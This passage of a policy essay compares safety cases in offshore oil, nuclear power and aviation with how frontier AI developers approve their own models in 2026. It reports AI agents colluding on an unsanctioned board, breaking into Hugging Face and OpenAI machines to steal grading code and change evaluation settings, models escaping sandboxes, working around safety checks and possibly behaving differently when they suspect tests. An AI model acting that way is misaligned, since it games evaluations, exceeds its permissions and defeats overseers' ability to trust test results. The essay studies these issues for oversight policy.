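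These are good arguments for a higher threshold after approval, but they don't justify ignoring a 12% risk that falls below it. Suppose a repair costs 4 and cuts the chance of a harm of 100 from 12% to 2%. It prevents expected harm of 10, so the company should make the repair even though stopping the system would be a mistake. The cost of a shutdown is also no reason to look less hard for new evidence, and looking is usually inexpensive. At Fukushima, TEPCO and NISA neglected both repairs and the search for evidence.

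A company partly controls how expensive it is to stop operating. An operator that never arranges a backup supply makes its plant more expensive to shut down, so a reviewer who only compares costs will treat it more leniently than a competitor that planned ahead.

### Expiry dates and triggers

An expiry date puts the burden of proof back on the operator on a known day. American reactor licenses expire, and the operator has to apply for renewal. But the reviewer is still judging a running plant that is expensive to stop, and may examine only part of it. American renewal reviews concentrate on how the operator will manage aging equipment and leave most of the original design alone. In February 2011, a month before the tsunami, the Japanese regulator NISA approved ten more years of operation for the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi.

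The time between license renewals also matters. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would lengthen renewals from 20 years to 40. The agency argues that most American reactors have already run for more than 40 years and follow approved programs for managing their age. That is a reasonable argument about worn pipes and cables, but new knowledge about earthquakes or floods could go unconsidered for decades.

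A safety case can also expire after a set amount of use instead of on a set date. ONR's *Review and Consideration of EC 371321/371221* (2024) concerns a case for running reactors beyond 16.5 terawatt-days, a measure of the total energy their cores have produced. Graphite wears out with use, so a limit based on energy output tracks the hazard more closely than a date would.

A *preset trigger* is a condition, agreed in advance, that forces a review, like the limit on cracked bricks. Its advantage is that the parties set it before they know who will benefit, when the company still needs the regulator's approval and has little reason to argue for a lax limit. It works best for damage that inspectors can count. For a hazard like a tsunami, the trigger would have to be a finding. TEPCO could have agreed to report any credible calculation above the design height within a month, and to protect its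 backup power within a year unless it could show that the calculation was wrong. NISA would then have received the 15.7-meter figure in 2008.

NISA might still have done nothing, given what NAIIC found about it. A trigger works only if people enforce it, which is a good reason to publish both the limit and the measurements. The Ferret had to use freedom of information law to learn how many bricks had cracked at Torness.

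Preparing for a possible shutdown also helps, because it can reduce the loss from stopping. If the owner of the system in the example had arranged a substitute in advance, so that stopping caused a further loss of only 3 instead of 15, the threshold after approval would have been 8%, and evidence of a 12% chance of harm would have been enough to stop the system.

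## Frontier AI developers that accept their own safety cases

In late 2026, an AI developer can usually release a new model once its own executives are satisfied, whereas EDF can't restart a cracked reactor until a regulator accepts its safety argument. The developer's staff test the model and write up the risks for the executives, and the public gets part of that documentation on launch day.

### What developers publish and who approves it

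A developer's safety framework is its policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. The developer also publishes a *system card* with each major model, describing the tests and their results. Anthropic occasionally publishes a risk report as well. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic ran most of the tests in it, though it says that outside testers' input contributes to its launch decisions.

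OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic leave the final decision to senior managers, so the people who accept the safety argument work for the company that wants to sell the model. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and a board committee can review the decision. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a safety case once a model reaches certain danger thresholds, and an internal body has to approve it before release. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision to its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer".

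Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came close to a license condition because they committed the company to hold back more capable models until it had matching safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to test its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish the findings, but it can keep that commitment whatever the tests show. OpenAI's 2025 framework also left room to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

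Under California law, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can now face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An offshore operator can also be penalized for departing from its accepted safety case. But unlike the operator, the developer can change its text without anyone's acceptance, though it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is in effect a safety case, though it isn't called one. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, has a core argument and eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The section also lists its limitations and includes Claude's review of the assessment. In the same report, Anthropic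 updated two of the thresholds it measures its models against.

Anthropic's risk report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier company, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Regulators also weigh benefits, as the FDA does with heart pumps, but the FDA does not earn money from them.

Anthropic also used the report to disclose things that made it look bad. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the worst of them. Anthropic first released models with filters against helping anyone build a biological weapon in May 2025, but the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. The Nimrod safety case similarly relied on fire protection that the aircraft did not have, though an inquiry revealed the RAF's mistake after 14 deaths, whereas Anthropic published its own.

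### Claude Mythos 5.2, from tests to launch

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each of these system cards in detail, quotes some of the biological evidence. In one exercise, teams used the model on a problem about phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overrating the novelty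 of small variations on existing work.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which it had described in the September card as functionally replacing rare expert talent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. EDF's limit of 350 cracked bricks was explicit, so it did not raise this question.

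To test for misalignment, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and watched whether it tried to access credentials or files outside the sandbox. It did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 five months earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior as low.

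| Date | Models | Anthropic's published rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Low |

The rating went up in August, after Anthropic began disclosing that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A rating is more useful if it rises in response to bad news. But Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three weeks after publishing the higher rating, so it isn't clear what would happen if the next rating is "moderate". In April, Anthropic had already written that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and that this level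 of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. It released the more capable Mythos 5 two months later.

(The words themselves can slip. On 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected the Mythos 5 system card because the summary gave the risk as "low" and the detailed section as "very low".)

Mowshowitz calls these ratings "a function of vibes" because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment. He thinks the judgments are mostly good, and he tentatively accepts "low" for Mythos 5.2. Relying on judgment is not itself a problem, since British offshore inspectors also rely on professional judgment more than calculation. The problem is that Anthropic, unlike the inspectors, has a product waiting to launch.

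He disputes Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Days before the launch, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three.

### A model that suspects a test

Much of the evidence for a low rating comes from watching the model in tests. When the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The institute reported this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, about three weeks after the launch. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that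 make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Suppose a model acts unsafely in 10% of risky situations it believes are real, but in only 1% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, testers will see unsafe behavior 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% of the time, or about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 20% of real cases, it will act unsafely in 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% of them, or 8.2%. The testers' result, though honestly reported, would understate the real rate by a factor of six.

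Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting on it. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But the card gives little or no indication of how the choices changed, so readers can't tell how much to discount the good results.

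Believing that it is being tested could also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and broke into outside systems. A model that thinks nothing is at stake may be more reckless than it would be in real use, in which case tests would overstate the danger.

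Anthropic's August report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that Mythos 5.2's suspicions of being tested make its real-world behavior harder to predict. Anthropic also monitored real internal use of Mythos 5.1 and detected the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This is probably better evidence than test results, since the model has more reason to think the work is real, but it depends on the monitors noticing such behavior.

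The trend steadily weakens pre-release testing as a basis for approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview privately considered that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. The institute wants to shift the emphasis to staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorization.

### Arguing for a model that already exists

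Feakins, Habli and Morgan complain that AI safety cases justify finished models. Researchers recommend safety cases for AI because aviation and nuclear power have used them, but Feakins and colleagues point out that this reasoning works only if AI developers also adopt the techniques those industries used. A developer that uses the name without the engineering benefits from the older industries' reputation without doing the work that earned it.

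Most proposals for AI safety cases concentrate on a "deployment window" and leave out earlier decisions. A safety case that began with the design might record a decision to change the training so that the model learned less about weapons, or a discussion among managers of whether a faster architecture would make the model's reasoning harder to read. One published sketch about cyberattacks also connects a claim directly to evidence with no argument between them, the same step at which the propane company overlooked its shared power supply.

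Proponents can reply that safety reviews need not wait until launch. Joshua Clymer and others, in one of the early papers that Feakins and colleagues criticize, noted that their framework could also apply to decisions about whether to continue training. Anthropic's August report covers a review before the company uses a model internally, and it describes the sandboxes for training and evaluation. These steps come before launch, though still after most of the design. Feakins and colleagues also accept that the AI work uses rigorous evaluation methods and is not intended to approve systems automatically.

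Ryan Greenblatt worries about the "epistemic effects" of safety cases on the people who write them, since someone assigned to argue that a model is safe will start looking at the evidence from that side. Greenblatt also doubts that companies would stop if they could not make a safety case. If they would not, they may cite good test results in a safety case but change nothing after bad ones.

Clymer thinks writing a safety case helps researchers mostly because it makes them spell out their reasoning. His example is a failure that tests will probably miss but that is common enough to show up in use. If a model fails once in 100,000 conversations, 10,000 test conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure, but a million conversations a day will produce about ten. A researcher who has to write down why the tests are enough will probably notice this problem, while one who only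 reports the scores may not.

METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provides a little evidence for Greenblatt's side. In the part about automated research, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, drawn too much from a small survey, and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it. All three mistakes made the model look safer or the argument stronger. Three mistakes are not many, and an outsider found them, but a writer with no stake in the conclusion should have made mistakes in both directions.

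METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because since the model's release its own tests had supported that conclusion and no one had publicly reported the model automating a field. Arguments from a clean record failed for the Nimrod and the space shuttle, since a flawed aircraft can fly for decades without showing the flaw. This argument is better because many people were trying to get the model to do research, and success would have been hard to miss.

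### Who briefs the outside evaluators

Anthropic chooses its evaluators and decides what they see. It does not pay METR for testing. METR's summary for Mythos 5.2 describes an unpaid agreement, and in August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess, but evaluators still depend on that developer for access.

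In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but they were too easy to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one staff interview and ten business days with the model. In September, Anthropic pledged in a White House accord with other companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

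METR (2026) wrote that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not try to judge the model's alignment. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. Someone who reads only that METR tested Mythos 5.2 before release could easily take this for an endorsement of the whole model, including the "low" rating for misalignment.

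METR did look at misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

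The deeper access in October created a different problem, which was that everyone except METR had to take more on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and its agreement let it disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

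This resembles Downer's description of the FAA, where outsiders trust an aircraft because they trust the people who examined it. It can work if those people are willing to speak up, and METR's blunt review of the February report is some evidence that METR is. But METR can only publish an opinion, sometimes months after the model has gone on sale, whereas the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft.

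### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. On 19 July, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026).

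The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework formally tracked cybersecurity mainly as something a model might help people do. It put "undermining safeguards" in a separate group of research categories, for which OpenAI promised further study instead of the full set of thresholds and safeguard reports. OpenAI had therefore publicly named the danger a year before the break-in but had not made any of its decisions depend on it.

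Anthropic's documents were no better at predicting its incidents. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, repeated that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and six days later the company began disclosing the break-ins.

At both companies, the accidents happened during testing. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". A safety case for release would not have covered these accidents, because the evaluation meant to supply its evidence was the dangerous activity. They are the strongest support so far for the through-life safety case of Feakins and colleagues, which would have treated a test with hundreds of capable agents as itself a hazard.

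### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Both accounts are in the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

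Outsiders can't tell who is right because they have seen neither the messages nor the investigation. Companies have secrets that staff may not share, even with a friendly evaluator. But outside evaluators learn a lot from employees who are willing to tell them where to look. After October, OpenAI employees have a reason to check with a lawyer before doing so, even if OpenAI's account is correct in every detail.

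### Whether the US testing framework is a license

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the US government can get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as "safe for general use" and said the company would first deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that these interventions amount to licensing in practice.

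Formally, the government has no power to refuse a launch. Unlike a British platform operator that starts up without an accepted safety case, an American developer breaks no rule in the order by declining to take part. But a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best models for 19 days would be foolish to launch without finding out what officials think, so in that sense the government can already refuse.

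The Trump administration's arrangement lacks the other parts of a licensing system. The British offshore regulator has to give reasons for its demands, and its tests for acceptance are public. As of early November 2026, the administration was refusing to release information on its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders cannot tell from the return of Anthropic's models whether the company had made them safer, shown officials better evidence, or simply persuaded the officials.

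That leaves the public with weak evidence that a model is safe. If it stays on sale, people may assume that the government has reviewed it and found it safe, even though no official has to certify this.

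## Whether safety cases reduce risk, and how to guard against empty ones

No AI developer has yet had to get a regulator to accept a safety case, so evidence on whether this requirement would make AI safer has to come from older industries. The British offshore oil industry provides the most. Every installation there has needed an accepted safety case since the end of November 1995, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has evaluated the rules several times.

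### Hazards that companies found while writing

The best evidence for safety cases is that companies changed their equipment while preparing them. One operator spent £6 million correcting the relief pipework on a 1970s platform, to which it had later connected a pipeline from another field. Another company moved its living quarters 70 meters away, a distance it chose by calculating what would happen if a riser on the main complex failed (a riser is a pipe that carries oil or gas between the seabed and the platform). Wilkinson, who describes both cases, adds that some onshore chemical sites discovered while writing their reports that they could store smaller amounts of dangerous substances.

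These examples are good evidence that writing a safety case can expose a hazard the company has missed, but weak evidence of how often it does. Wilkinson names no companies, and he helped develop the offshore rules during ten years at HSE, so he was well placed to hear about successes and had some reason to remember them. The operator with the new living quarters might also have moved them whatever the law required, because many of the men who died on Piper Alpha had been sheltering in the accommodation block.

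HSE's reviewers found problems too, and by March 1995 they had sent companies 13 notes about faults that had to be resolved before acceptance and 575 about faults that might prevent it, according to HSE. Companies responded by installing new equipment and improving fire protection on escape routes, among other changes. Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that HSE accepted all 225 safety cases for existing installations, but accepted many only after the company had committed to major improvements. The lack of refusals therefore doesn't show that HSE approved safety cases automatically.

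If most of the benefit comes from preparing the case, as Wilkinson thinks, a company that pays consultants to write it loses much of that benefit, as does an AI developer that has a model draft one. According to HSE's evaluation, companies assessed their installations thoroughly partly because they knew a regulator would probe the result, and this indirect effect may have been as large as the direct effect of the regulator's questions, or larger. Preparing a safety case may therefore do much less good if nobody competent will read it.

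### Official evaluations

In its 1995 evaluation, HSE added up the deaths predicted in 13 safety cases that contained enough data. The total was four a year before the planned improvements and about 1.2 afterwards, a fall of 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

This is weak evidence because the figures came from the safety cases, in which companies estimated the risk before and after improvements, some of them only planned. The starting figure also looks too high. If all 225 installations had been as dangerous as these 13, about 69 people would have died each year, the equivalent of a Piper Alpha every two and a half years. Either the 13 were much worse than average or the companies had overestimated the danger. HSE itself thought the reduction had several causes, including changes that companies would have made anyway.

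HSE also paid researchers at Aberdeen University to survey the industry. Nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other 12 gave more credit to the Cullen report. Among 1,102 offshore workers, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that risks were under control, but more than a fifth believed that HSE wrote the safety cases. The workers' confidence may have been justified, but an empty safety case that HSE had accepted would probably have reassured them just as well.

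HSE put the cost of the safety case rules at £1.2 to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. The industry's trade association put the cost of meeting all the new offshore regulations at £5 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Complete Safety Improvements* (1995). HSE had forecast benefits of £2.6 to £4.6 billion over 15 years, mostly from fewer ordinary accidents, with £1.1 billion from a lower risk of catastrophe.

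Later evaluations relied mostly on opinion. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations*, asked whether a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. Twenty of 21 duty holders, 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors agreed. The one duty holder who disagreed said that a company's whole safety management system controls its hazards, "not just one safety case that few people read". Burger concluded that the regime was "fit for purpose". The review was supposed to establish whether the regulations had reduced the risk of major accidents, but the opinions of people who work under them can't establish this.

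### Fewer leaks, for several possible reasons

Oil and gas leaks are a better measure, because disasters like Piper Alpha start with a leak. HSE and the industry grade each leak as minor, significant or major, and significant and major leaks have become much rarer.

| Period | Major and significant releases |
|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | 139 |
| 2001–02 | 113 |
| 2010–11 | 73 |
| 2011–12 | 52 |
| 2024 | 27 |
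| 2025 | 19 |

The early figures come from wired-gov's *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2*, the middle pair from HRreview's *Oil and gas sector improves health and safety record*, and the last two from OEUK (2026), which warns that its data are unofficial and unvalidated. The definitions have also changed. Some releases of diesel and hydraulic oil went ungraded for a time but are now graded, and HSE (2025) told a meeting with industry and unions that some large gas releases in 2024 had received a lower grade because of where they happened. Still, changes in counting are unlikely to explain a fall of more than 80%.

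Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, tried to find out how much of the fall in releases was due to the regulations. They counted releases between 1995 and 2011 and adjusted for the number of installations and their age, type, location and water depth. Releases fell by about 3.2% a year, or roughly 40% over the period.

The study's data cannot show that safety cases caused the fall. The series starts when the regime was nearly complete, and the rules covered every British installation, so there is no earlier period or comparison group. The downward trend also stops being statistically significant once the model includes the price of oil. One version of the model then estimates almost no decline, and another estimates a steeper one with a wide margin of error. Oil became much more expensive in the study's later years, so it is hard to separate the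 effect of time from the effect of companies having more money. The study also lacked data on what operators spent on maintenance and how HSE targeted its inspections.

The timing of the improvement does not fit the safety case explanation well. In the same study's year-by-year estimates, releases per installation stay within about 8% of their 1995 level until 2004, then drop, and are about 40% lower by 2008. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, but it is probably an artifact because it clashes badly with the official counts. If safety cases had caused most of the improvement, some of it would probably have appeared in the first nine years, though a slow change in how companies manage safety could take that long to show.

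Other changes match the timing of the improvement at least as well. HSE and the industry were running a joint campaign against leaks by 2001, and HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* describes official targets for reducing the serious ones. New regulations cut the paperwork from 2006. According to HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020), a production platform with a 25-year life needs six submissions under the new rules, compared with about 16 under the old ones, which let HSE move staff from reading safety cases to inspecting platforms. So part of the improvement may have come from checking the document less and the equipment more. Inspectors still use the safety case to decide what to check, so the effects of the document and of inspection are hard to separate.

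Output has also fallen since 1999, which leaves less oil and gas to leak. Even so, releases rose in 2024, and at the same meeting a union raised maintenance backlogs and members' fear of speaking up. Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha, had a major release in February 2026. OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) puts it at about 500 kilograms of hydraulic oil and lists it as the first major release in more than two years.

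Britain has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but this is limited evidence that safety has improved. British offshore production was only about 21 years old when Piper Alpha happened. If such disasters occurred on average once every 21 years and nothing had improved, there would be about a one in six chance of having none in the 38 years since.

### The lack of controlled studies

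Researchers have written a great deal about how to structure, review and even automatically generate safety cases, so a lack of interest does not explain the shortage of evidence that Habli and colleagues noted. In a report on introducing safety cases into hospitals, the Health Foundation, a British charity, wrote of "potential benefits", such as more structured thinking about risk among clinicians.

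Nancy Leveson has written that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she cites no source for this and that the North Sea figures don't support it. He agrees with her that rigorous studies are scarce. Disasters are too rare to yield useful statistics, and ordinary injury rates are a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. He relies on a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the safety case regulations improved the search for hazards, and mixed views on whether they improved safety culture. But the review covered perceived benefits, so it is largely another collection of opinions.

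A regulator could run a better test by requiring safety cases from a randomly chosen group of plants two years before the rest, then comparing the hazards that each group finds and repairs. HSE gave all existing offshore installations the same deadline, which was understandable after 167 deaths but left no comparison group.

There is fairly good evidence that writing and reviewing a safety case can remove hazards, but poor evidence on how much this reduces accidents overall. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft left a fatal hazard in place, so the outcome depends heavily on how an organization does the work. Critics and supporters have proposed several safeguards.

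### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave (2017) hoped that renaming safety cases "risk cases" would stop their authors from assuming that the system was safe. He also wanted the cases to be short, proportionate to the danger and easy to understand.

The Ministry of Defence did not adopt Haddon-Cave's proposed name, "risk cases", though the change would have been easy, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual still uses "safety cases". This probably mattered less than Haddon-Cave feared, because a consultant whose client wants every risk marked "controlled" has the same incentive under either name. Changing the required contents might help. For example, each case could begin with a list of the risks that nobody has yet controlled, with the name of the manager who has agreed to accept each one.

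### A team paid to disagree

A stronger remedy for one-sided safety cases is to pay other engineers to argue that the system is unsafe. Clymer and others similarly proposed, in an early paper on AI safety cases, that regulators read a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Wilkinson thinks a good regulator already does this by challenging the operator. But a regulator sees the case late and has many others to read, while an opposing team could spend months on one system. Such an arrangement would also have given Thiokol's engineers an accepted role in arguing against the Challenger launch the night before, instead of leaving them to improvise it.

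Hiring a second group of specialists to challenge the safety case adds expense, and they may be scarce. If the company pays them per hazard, they will report many trivial ones, such as loose handrails. If it employs them permanently, they may hold back criticism to protect their careers. Someone must still judge between the two sides, which took a judge 100 days at the Windscale Inquiry.

With an opposing team, a regulator can measure how good a review is, which outsiders can rarely do. Before handing over the safety case for the propane tank, the regulator could plant ten known errors in it. Suppose the team finds eight of them, along with 12 real errors. If it catches real errors as reliably as planted ones, there were about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 real errors, and about three remain. Real errors are probably harder to spot, so three is probably an underestimate. If the team finds only two of the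 ten planted errors, its approval is very weak evidence that the tank is safe.

### Reviewers the developer doesn't choose

Reviewers who depend on the developer for access or future work have a reason to be lenient. The offshore industry addresses this by having the operator pay for the review but not choose the reviewer. When 320 installations moved to the 2015 regulations, the regulator charged their operators about £2.6 million for its assessments, or about £8,000 per installation, by Burger's figures. The operators' own spending on the transition was about £43 million. The fee was small next to the cost of preparing the safety case, though these were updates to existing cases and a first review would cost more.

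Expertise is harder to obtain than independence. If Downer is right that the FAA can't match the expertise of Boeing's engineers, a regulator of frontier AI would struggle even more, because most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them and earn far more than officials do. Replacing a reviewer who can follow the argument with an independent one who can't would be no improvement.

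### Workers as authors

Having the people who run a system write its safety case addresses the kind of error that filled the Nimrod documents. HSE's 1995 evaluation found that this is hard to arrange. Offshore workers were relatively unlikely to have helped prepare their installation's safety case, and 19% of their safety representatives didn't know that management had to consult them. Companies often hired contractors for the numerical risk assessment because they had no one who could do it.

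Involving workers in writing safety cases takes them away from other work, and they may no longer notice a hazard, such as a hot pipe, that they have lived with for years. They also need to be able to write down bad news without losing their jobs. In AI, the equivalent workers are the staff who train and test the models, and the dismissals at OpenAI have probably discouraged them from doing so.

### Publication

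Publishing safety cases lets outsiders look for errors that the writer and reviewer both missed. But it can give away trade secrets or help attackers, and lawyers will prefer vaguer wording. Wilkinson also points out that the public usually sees only the accepted safety case and none of the arguments that led to it. A regulator could publish its questions and what the company changed in response. That would reveal less about the technology than the full case would, but more about how well the reviewer did the job.

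### Risk reports or safety cases for AI

Joshua Clymer and Ryan Greenblatt would rather have AI developers publish risk reports than safety cases for now. A risk report describes the dangers a company sees, and it need not conclude that the model is safe. Clymer's reasons are largely practical. He thinks American lawmakers are less likely to require safety cases because they take more work and restrict AI development much more tightly. He would also avoid the term "safety case" in the United States because people associate it with slow European regulation.

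Greenblatt doubts that companies could write strong safety cases soon, because they would need much better security and much better protection against models that scheme against their developers. Since he also doubts that a company would stop if it could not make a safety case, he would rather researchers collect evidence that could convince people who disagree about the risk.

Supporters of requiring a safety case before release argue that the developer chooses to release the model and so should have to justify it. Buhl and colleagues add that the requirement can outlast any list of specific rules, because the developer must find an argument that fits whatever it has built. Supporters expect risk reports to become a formality, with companies disclosing a danger and launching anyway. Events in 2026 gave this expectation some support, when Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk and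 kept releasing models.

Advocates of risk reports instead expect that if the law demands a convincing safety case that nobody can honestly write, companies will write a dishonest one and an overworked regulator will accept it. The public would then have an official approval rather than a frank account of the danger.

Suppose that publishing risk reports stops one dangerous release in ten, through embarrassment or lawsuits, and that a strict reviewer of safety cases with the power to refuse would stop six in ten. A lax reviewer stops none, because everyone assumes that an approved release is safe. Requiring safety cases is then a better policy than publishing risk reports if the chance of getting a strict reviewer is above one in six. That may seem likely to people who have watched HSE's inspectors, but less so to people who remember the 737 MAX.

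Risk reports have shown the slanted reasoning that Greenblatt worries about. The three mistakes that METR found in Anthropic's February 2026 report all favored the company. Unlike an offshore safety case, the company's August report has no reader who can reject it.

Existing offshore installations could keep operating for two and a half years after the rules took effect while their owners wrote safety cases and HSE questioned them. AI developers could have a similar transition period, but it would have to be much shorter because they now replace their best models every few months.

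A safety case requirement might also block deployment for years. Clymer does not expect anyone to be able to give high assurance against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years, though he thinks careful developers could become more than 90% confident. By that estimate, a regulator with standards close to those for nuclear power would have to refuse such a system. Greenblatt takes this as a sign that companies and governments won't accept the requirement in time, while its supporters see it as the reason to have the requirement.
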